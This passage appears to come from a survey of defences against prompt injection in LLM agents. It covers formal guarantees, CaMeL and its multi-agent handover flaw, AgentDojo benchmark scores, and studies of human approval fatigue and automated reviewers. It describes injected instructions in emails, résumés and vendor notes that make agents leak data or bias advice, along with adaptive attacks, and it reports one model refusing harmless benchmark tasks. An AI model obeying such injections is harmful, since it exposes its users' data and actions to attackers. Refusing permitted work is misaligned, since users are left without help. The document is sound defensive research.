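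Costa and colleagues proved that FIDES satisfies a guarantee called explicit secrecy. It rules out direct flows, such as copying a secret into a message that an attacker can read, but it doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent emails a supplier only when the user's calendar mentions a merger, the supplier can infer the merger from receiving the email, even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent to do anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out clues such as the timing and size of network messages.

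Garby, Gordon and Sands proved something stronger for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. The property is called noninterference. If two runs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer can't tell them apart. Language models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of what the observer sees. It makes one allowance, which is that secrets may affect whether the program finishes. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the observer's probabilities in the two cases, and $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the chances that the program never finishes, then

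$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \le \frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2},$$

where the sum runs over everything the observer might see. If the program always finishes, the right side is zero and the observer learns nothing.

A computer checked the proof, and the theorems cover the actual interpreter that calls the language model. The guarantee applies to every program in the language, including programs the model writes. This is a big advance on FIDES, whose theorem covers only one way of running an agent. But the guarantee assumes the labels are correct. If a programmer labels an outsider's invitation as trusted, the interpreter will enforce that wrong label.

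Noninterference also forbids some behavior that users want. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. This violates noninterference because a stranger receives private data, even though the user asked for it. Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same software checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, for any two values of the user's data that an attacker can tell apart by using an injection, some input to the imaginary agent would also reveal the difference.

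By this standard, an injection that makes the assistant send the user's calendar doesn't cause a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. Sending a password reset code would be a leak, because no meeting request would have produced one. The plan already determines what the agent may disclose, so nobody has to write a policy listing it.

Dongol's main result concerns a "fence" that, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently removes every tool an injection could use. With a fence, any plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof, which was also checked by computer, assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the user's secrets. The fence must be in place by the first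 untrusted read. If the agent reads a stranger's email before the fence is in place, the injection can still send out whatever the agent remembered from earlier, even if the fence is added before the agent opens the secret file.

The calendar assistant needs to send an email after reading the calendar, so a fence around email would make its task impossible. This problem wouldn't show up in the theorem, because the imaginary agent has the same fence. As Dongol points out, software that refuses every tool call is perfectly secure in this sense.

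The result also depends on seven assumptions about the finished system. For example, the software has to check every tool call and every read of untrusted content, and displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's website. Some common features break these assumptions, such as memory that carries text between sessions or a browser the agent can use without checks. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations can't count as a trusted source. Dongol also leaves out attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data, so the theorem doesn't cover an invitation that makes the assistant delete tomorrow's meetings.

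Relative security can also permit more disclosure than it seems to. Suppose the assistant is supposed to tell a caller whether one guess at a PIN is correct, but an injection makes it reveal the whole PIN. This counts as secure because, for any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart, even though a caller would normally need many guesses to learn the whole PIN. Dongol also defines a stricter version of the property.

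### Several protected agents can be unsafe together

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that such a system isn't safe even if each agent uses CaMeL.

They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained an injected instruction, and the coordinator had a quarantined model summarize them. Up to this point CaMeL worked, and both agents followed their original plans. The coordinator then asked a third agent to send the summary and included its text in the request. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

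Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this problem is general. If agents can freely pass results to each other, any system of two or more agents with a source of untrusted data has some request for which that data can shape an agent's plan. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, and data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. If a plan's choice of branch depends on untrusted data, an attacker can still influence which branch the agents follow, but can't add a new one.

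An entry in a pattern catalog therefore has to specify how the design behaves alongside a copy of itself. Cordeiro and colleagues judged whether their patterns could be combined by reading the descriptions, and a reader could easily have missed this flaw.

### Why a correct policy is hard to write

Even a perfect interpreter enforces only the policy it is given. For the calendar assistant, someone has to decide whether the body of an email may contain untrusted text. Forbidding it prevents the assistant from sending John the schedule, because outsiders can add entries to the calendar, but allowing it lets an attacker's words reach John. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message, which is sensible for a summary of web pages but does not stop a forged request for approval. Labeling each part of an entry separately would help, because the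 policy could then allow meeting times and block descriptions, but someone would have to label every part of every tool's results.

Whether an agent should trust a piece of data can also depend on the request. A policy for payments should normally reject an account number from a website. But a user may ask the agent to look up a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, in which case the account number has to come from the website. Garby, Gordon and Sands handle this with an explicit "endorse" command that relabels a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Their agent decides what to endorse before it reads any outside data, so an injection can't trigger an endorsement. Endorsing data also can't break the guarantee that secrets stay secret, but it does remove protection against an attacker who changes the data itself, such as the account number.

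Endorsement is less risky when the data can take only a few values. If a quarantined model sorts an email into one of eight categories, the attacker controls at most three bits. But the harm depends on what those bits decide, not just how many there are. One bit is trivial if it decides the subject line of a reply, but serious if it decides whether to pay an invoice.

Policies for individual tool calls can miss problems that arise from several calls combined. For instance, an agent might be allowed to copy a private file into a shared folder and also to send a guest a link to that folder, which together could expose the file to the guest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists this problem among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses, along with side channels and the assumption that the policies are specified correctly.

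CaMeL's designers acknowledged that prompt injection was not fully solved and that users would have to write and maintain policies. Willison doubted that ordinary users could do this, since he had trouble with such policies himself after two decades of work on application security. If the policy is too strict, the agent keeps asking for permission and people stop reading the requests. Strict policies also make the agent much less useful. CaMeL completed only about half as many banking tasks when Garby and colleagues turned its policies on.

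Good default policies from each tool's vendor would spare users much of this work. A vendor can know that sending money is consequential and that web pages are untrusted, but not whether John should see the titles of the user's medical appointments.

### Can a general-purpose agent be safe?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current kinds of language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead and combining several patterns in each.

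Their hardest case is a software engineering agent, which reads documentation online, installs packages and changes code. Any page or package it reads could contain an injection. The attack may also be hard to notice, since a hijacked agent could write the harmful step into the program rather than carry it out itself. Restricting the agent to trusted sources would make it safer but much less useful.

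In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found, a quarantined model reads a package's documentation and turns it into a strictly formatted list of the package's functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent that writes the code sees only this list, without explanations or examples. They claim only that an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. Commenting on their work, Willison wasn't sure that 30 characters was short enough. He imagined a function called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which alludes to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files.

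The work on FIDES helps explain why this case is so hard. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data is. Sending John the schedule is close to data-independent, since the agent can plan both calls in advance and pass the schedule along in a variable. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the agent can't know what to do until it reads the list. Fixing a bug is usually like the to-do list, because the agent reads an error message, opens a file, runs a test and decides what to do next from the result.

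Dongol's theorems don't cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because there is no fixed plan and so no imaginary agent to compare them with. Garby, Gordon and Sands's guarantee is the best formal reply to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, since it doesn't require anyone to restrict the agent to certain tasks beforehand. In practice, though, once a coding agent read an untrusted web page, everything it wrote afterward would be untrusted too. Somebody would have to endorse the result before the agent could use it for something consequential, and endorsing a long piece of code gives the attacker far more than three bits.

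Jacob and colleagues replied with a working example. Their system fixes bugs described in reports that anyone can submit. A quarantined agent reads the report, examines the code and fills in a form with the category of the bug, the likely size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning agent sees the form but not the report, and writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. A final agent makes the repair from the form and the chosen plan. The system fixed 45.0% of the bugs in a standard test set, compared with 68.3% for an unprotected agent, so the form evidently leaves out a lot of the useful information in a bug report.

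This is progress on a task that the standard dual-model design can't handle. But it solves a narrower problem than the one Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described, because it treats only the bug report as untrusted. The agents read the project's code freely, so an instruction hidden in one of its third-party packages would reach all of them. Jacob and colleagues also exclude attacks that merely mislead the agent. For example, somebody could report a sound permission check as faulty, hoping that the agent weakens it.

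The form took considerable testing to get right, and Jacob and colleagues list the difficulty of designing such forms as a limitation. A shopping agent needed a different form, with two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review. Each new kind of work may need its own form, an approach close to the application-specific design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had recommended.

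## Benchmark tests of agent security patterns

Benchmarks test an agent on the same tasks with and without an attack and count the outcomes. They help answer two questions that even a computer-checked proof leaves open: whether programmers built the system that the proof describes, and how much work the protected agent can still do.

### How AgentDojo tests a defense

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is now a common benchmark for defenses against prompt injection. It simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has invented data and tools for reading or changing it. The benchmark includes 97 legitimate tasks, such as summarizing a day's appointments, some of which take up to 18 tool calls. It also includes 27 attacker goals, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address.

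A single test case works like this:

1. The software plants an instruction that serves the attacker's goal in data the agent will read during the task, such as an email.
2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it with the tools.
3. Ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and compares the workplace before and after, to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

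Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well.

AgentDojo pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases across four environments. A later version increases the number of attacker goals in the office environment from 6 to 14, for a total of 949 cases.

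The two main scores are utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. They need to be read together, because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite carried out only 2.1% of the attacks, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Flash Lite also completed only 28% of the legitimate tasks.

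One of the first defenses tested on AgentDojo was a tool filter, a simple defense related to plan-then-execute. Before reading any data, the model picks the tools it will need, and the software disables the rest. The strongest single attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in almost half the cases without protection and in 7.5% with the filter. The filter did well because many of the tasks only require reading data, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something. It can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases.

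### What privilege separation costs

CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks but can make an agent much less useful. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL, an unprotected agent and the paper's own design, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the Twin Agent design, one model reads the untrusted text and sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second model, which takes the actions. A detector screens each hint.

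*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) separates privileges differently. Trusted software holds the sensitive data and carries out the actions, while the language model works with short summaries and reference numbers. The table compares these designs with Jacob and colleagues' data-type approach and with CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Test | Model | Protection | Utility without → with protection | Attack success without → with protection |
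|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| Ma and Schmid, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | SecureClaw | 70.1% → 60.8% | 31.5% → 0.6% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-agent | GPT-4.1 | CaMeL in each agent | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
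| Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-agent | GPT-5.5 | CaMeL in each agent | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-agent | Claude Fable 5 | CaMeL in each agent | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| Jacob and colleagues, shopping | GPT-4o | Restricted data types | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Jacob and colleagues, scheduling | GPT-4o | Restricted data types | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
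| Jacob and colleagues, bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Restricted data types | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues tested CaMeL under somewhat unfavorable conditions. To save money, they let it retry a failed plan only 3 times instead of 10, which they say lowered its utility from about 35% to 30.9%. Even so, CaMeL reduced the agent's utility by almost half.

How much CaMeL lowers task completion depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks with it, while GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points. CaMeL requires the model to write a complete program before it sees any data, so a model that plans and codes well should lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues see this trend, but it is uneven. They also used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on managing industrial equipment, where GPT-5.5 lost only 5 points, GPT-4.1 lost 17, and Fable 5 lost 21. With 112 tasks, each score has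 a margin of error of about 6 to 9 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Most of the failures with CaMeL happened because the task turned out partway through to need another step, which the fixed plan couldn't accommodate. In some AssetOpsBench runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The agent that had requested the data didn't detect the substitution and continued with its plan.

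These figures probably understate the full loss from using CaMeL, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off its security policies and tested only its protection of the plan. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a smaller loss of 8.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a design that limits what one agent may delegate to another.

Restricting data types did not measurably reduce an agent's success rate when a few numbers or choices could convey what it needed. For example, Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent works from the median review scores, a design close to the map-reduce pattern. The bug-fixing agent, whose form omits much of each bug report, succeeded on a third fewer tasks.

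Twin Agent did much better at fixing bugs because its hints can contain ordinary language. On a similar set of bug reports, it fixed 62.5%, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected agent. However, it has no formal guarantee and relies on short injections being too weak to take over a strong model and get past the detector. Its performance on AgentDojo was also less even than its average suggests. Utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks but rose in the other three task suites.

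Four of the 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw. In each case the agent did something the policy allowed, such as directing a permitted type of action at the wrong person. CaMeL has the same difficulty with writing policies.

A protection's speed and cost depend mostly on whether it adds model calls. Twin Agent costs about twice as much per bug as an unprotected agent. SecureClaw's policy check is ordinary code and takes about 15 milliseconds, or 149 in a version that divides the check between two evaluators. Ma and Schmid put a typical model response at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule-based gate that uses no tokens (the units of text model providers charge for). The hosted models it was compared with cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The gated system reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused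 11.1% of legitimate actions. None of these figures includes the work of writing the policies, forms and tool descriptions.

The evidence doesn't cover all six patterns evenly. The action selector and context minimization patterns seem to have no published benchmark scores. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrated the six patterns with ten case studies, worked through on paper. ReversecLabs' *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns* separately implements each pattern as a small working program. These programs are for teaching, so they show that the patterns can be built, but not how well the patterns resist attack or how many tasks they can handle.

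### Filters and trained models

Filters are easier to add than a new architecture because they inspect what the agent reads or does and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Their main drawback is false alarms: the detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 stopped so many harmless tasks that it significantly reduced utility.

Newer filters vary widely in how many attacks they stop and how many tasks they let the agent complete. *CT0* (2026) reports a small test on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. The unprotected agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks and obeyed 16 of 64 attacks. One filter reduced the successful attacks to 4 but also reduced the completed tasks to 13. Another reduced the successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. A fixed text-matching rule blocked all 64 attacks, but this is weak evidence because it had only two attacks to match.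 The rule also reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 42 to 18 out of 64.

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injected instructions. The newer models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test resisted well without added protection. GPT-5.5 obeyed none of the 949 attacks and Fable 5 obeyed 1.5%, compared with 36.1% for GPT-4.1. The test can't separate the effect of training against injections from that of general improvement. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's utility by 13 points with no measurable gain in security.

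The zero doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can do without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may only reflect which attacks are in the benchmark, and they point to a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model. Defenses that did well against fixed attacks have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Filters and training are especially vulnerable to adaptive attackers because both depend on recognizing an attack, and an attacker can keep trying new ones.

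CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the text of the attack, so testing it mainly checks for mistakes in the code and assumptions. The multi-agent test revealed one such mistake, which let around nine attacks succeed even though every agent used CaMeL. All of them occurred at the handover between agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues had shown to be unsafe. They made up only 0.2% of the cases, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would look for requests that expose it.

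### What zero successes can prove

Suppose an agent resists all the attacks in a test of 600 cases. If each attack independently has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{600}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{600}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/600}\approx\frac{3}{600}=0.5\%.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as 0.5%. An email service whose agents face 10,000 attempts a day could therefore have up to 50 successful attacks a day. To lower that bound to one a day, the testers would need about 30,000 cases with no successful attacks.

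The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but AgentDojo's are not. Its original 629 cases reuse 27 attacker goals, often with the same wording, so a model that detects an attack in one task will probably detect it in others. If the result depended only on the attacker's goal, there would be just 27 independent trials, and the bound would be about 3/27, or 11%. The true bound is probably between that figure and the one that assumes independence, but it can't be determined from the number of cases alone.

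A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who learns from failures will stop using methods that don't work, and after one success can use the same method against every other user. The average success rate of a fixed set of attacks is then a poor predictor of whether the next attempt will succeed.

Twin Agent's results show that an upper bound based on fixed attacks can be far too low for adapted ones. None of the fixed attacks succeeded in 232 bug-fixing runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.3% on the success rate. When Hu and colleagues adapted the attack to their own design, it succeeded in 11 of 232 runs, or 4.7%, more than three times the bound. They left out a more thorough form of attack because it required too many resources.

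The researchers reran the 11 failed cases five times each, and none failed again, so they attributed the failures to chance. Chance failures still matter if an attacker can keep trying. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, an attacker who submitted 50 bug reports would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

### What a score adds to a catalog entry

A catalog entry for CaMeL could warn designers that it may halve the number of tasks an agent completes with some models and reduce it much less with others. Known uses and formal arguments don't provide that information. If a pattern has a setting that trades safety for usefulness, the entry could include results for several values. For example, Hu and colleagues found that longer hints helped Twin Agent fix more bugs but also made it easier to attack.

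The entry would need to include an unprotected agent's scores on the same test. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 2,240 AgentDojo runs, and the protected agent completed the user's task in 1,640 of them. But in the same setup, the unprotected agent completed only 9 of 120 harmless tasks, far fewer than unprotected agents usually complete on AgentDojo. The protected agent completed 88, which therefore looks like a bigger improvement than another team should expect.

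In Jacob and colleagues' shopping test, an attack counted as successful only if it worked in at least three of five runs, so one that worked in two was recorded as a failure. In their scheduling test, a leak counted only if a marker word from the user's private calendar appeared in an email, so the test could have missed a paraphrased leak.

Results from a single benchmark can be misleading. Ma and Schmid tested a defense called DRIFT on both AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, a separate set of 2,000 attacks. DRIFT let through 2.4% of attacks on AgentDojo and 87.8% on Agent Security Bench. Faramesh, another defense, let through 22.9% on AgentDojo and none on Agent Security Bench. Ma and Schmid had to adapt their competitors' software to run these tests, which may have put those defenses at a disadvantage, but the differences are large enough that quoting either benchmark's result alone is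 unsafe.

Scores also go out of date when models change. The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested for AgentDojo's first release completed less than 66% of its tasks, while GPT-5.5 completes 89%. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. On 20 banking cases, two current models resisted every attack without the gateway. Adding it reduced their utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The same gateway might have looked clearly successful in a test with a 2024 model.

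Models may also recognize a well-known benchmark. Fable 5 refused many of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the simulated workplaces with attacks. On the 45 tasks that Fable 5 didn't refuse, CaMeL reduced the model's utility from 91.1% to 84.4%, less than half the loss shown in the table. A catalog that gave only the table's result might overstate how much CaMeL reduces utility in ordinary use.

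A score can also become obsolete when people start giving agents different kinds of tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and sometimes follow helpful instructions from a third party. A defense that treats all outside instructions as hostile could do well on AgentDojo but fail on AgentDyn.

Test results stay valid longer if they don't depend on the model's ability to resist attacks. *Bounded Agents* inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been taken over, and checks whether the surrounding software blocks it. Ma and Schmid similarly sent 25 forged or altered requests and 4 valid ones to SecureClaw's trusted software, which refused all 25 and accepted the 4. A better model wouldn't change such results, but a new tool could if it let the agent act in a way the software didn't check.

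A designer would still have to test the finished system with its own tools and data. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, did this for an NVIDIA research assistant. They ran security attacks on it about 2,600 times with defenses and about as many times without, and published the record of every step. Other researchers can search those records for failures that the original scoring missed.

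## Human approval: experiments and usage records

AgentDojo and similar benchmarks run agents without human reviewers, so they can't test whether the person at a human checkpoint notices a harmful action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) includes the checkpoint as a pattern called Approval Gate and identifies its main difficulty as deciding how often the agent should ask. People who are asked too often click "approve" by reflex (approval fatigue), but an agent that asks too rarely can do irreversible damage.

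### Designing a checkpoint

A designer has to decide which actions trigger a request for approval. In Approval Gate, software blocks the actions on one list, allows those on another and sends everything else to a person. How an action is classified depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone can undo it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox. Examples in OpenAI's *Auto-review* include editing a file outside the permitted folders and visiting a new website. An agent can avoid some requests by taking reversible steps, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends preferring such steps.

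The approver also needs to see enough to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. In a harder case from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

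An approval can cover a single action or a whole class of actions. For example, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Hossain and colleagues recommend that trusted software, not the agent, supply the details of the action and check again if any of them change after the approval. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one email and send a different one.

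Approvals can also last longer than the user expects. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They found that old sessions of Anthropic's Claude Cowork kept their access to files, and they could find no way to revoke it within the app. They also found that the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval".

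If nobody answers an approval request, the agent can wait, give up or go ahead. If it goes ahead, the checkpoint only delays the action, and an attacker could time the attack for the middle of the night, when nobody is likely to respond. Giving up follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access unless a rule permits it, but the user may come back to unfinished work. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs without a user interface and its automated reviewer keeps blocking its actions, the program shuts down because no user is available to approve them. There is little evidence on which choice works best, since the main experiments had a person at the screen.

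### What earlier warnings taught

Research on security warnings gave reasons to doubt human approval long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. In the 2012 phone study, only 17% of participants looked at the permissions.

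But some warnings work. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users clicked through only about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third for Firefox users. The two browsers had different users as well as different designs, so design may not explain the whole gap.

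People have more reason to ignore an agent's permission request than a browser warning. The request usually appears because an action belongs to a broad category of mostly harmless actions, while a browser warning appears because software has found something suspicious.

### Do people catch an agent's bad actions?

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

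Approval fatigue would produce that decline, although testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest workers. Unlike developers on a real project, the testers couldn't damage anything they cared about by making a mistake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automated reviewer. Careful developers would probably do better, but the experiment didn't measure how much better.

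*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that overreached. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were traveling.

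Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers among four displays:

- A plain prompt, with which people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests.
- A prompt that also gave the exact details of the action (43.3%).
- The details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done (32.5%).
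- The same facts as in the log version, arranged around a statement of the action's overall effect (24.2%).

In the invoice example, the approver learns from that statement that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. The extra information seems to have helped a lot, but it is uncertain whether rearranging it helped. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also took about twice as long with it as with the plain prompt (a median of 33.2 seconds versus 16.3) and approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

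| Experiment | Approvers | Harmful or excessive requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Professional testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, overall effect stated | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People refused many more bad requests when such requests were common. Perhaps they stop looking for something they rarely see, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and types of harm. Hossain and colleagues say that future studies should vary how rare the violations are. Until someone does, a catalog shouldn't use the refusal rate from an experiment in which half the requests are harmful as an estimate for daily use.

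In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. Nobody told the participants to look for attacks. With an ordinary notice about risks, they noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time. A persistent reminder raised this to 20.0%, and alerts that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. Rarity can't explain these low rates, because every task contained an attack. Technical experts did no better than other participants. People were concentrating on finishing the task, and many who missed an attack came away trusting the agent more because it had displayed warnings.

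Reviewers miss ordinary errors too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people program with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the available checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did better just after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, fixing 12 of 24 hidden faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that seeing a check fail makes people more alert only briefly.

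A longer record of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in lists of the agent's steps. A new display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

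### How developers use approval

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they evidently read plans. However, they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

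Many users turn off human approval for some or all commands. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed anything run by Python, which in practice means almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own Codex users had similar Python rules.

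Experienced users are more likely to let Claude Code run by itself, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, which summarizes a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval was then the default setting. Part of the increase may therefore come from users changing that setting over time.

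The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work well for a long programming job, where a user can usually undo a bad change, but stepping in after the agent has sent an email can't unsend it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, with slight overlap, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is, but it does show that users may turn off a checkpoint they find annoying and then not have it when they need it.

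### Automated reviewers

Developers can cut the number of approval requests without removing all protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a separate AI agent reviewed them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

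Anthropic's version, called auto mode, gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This is a form of privilege separation, since it keeps an attacker's text and the agent's justifications away from the model that grants permission.

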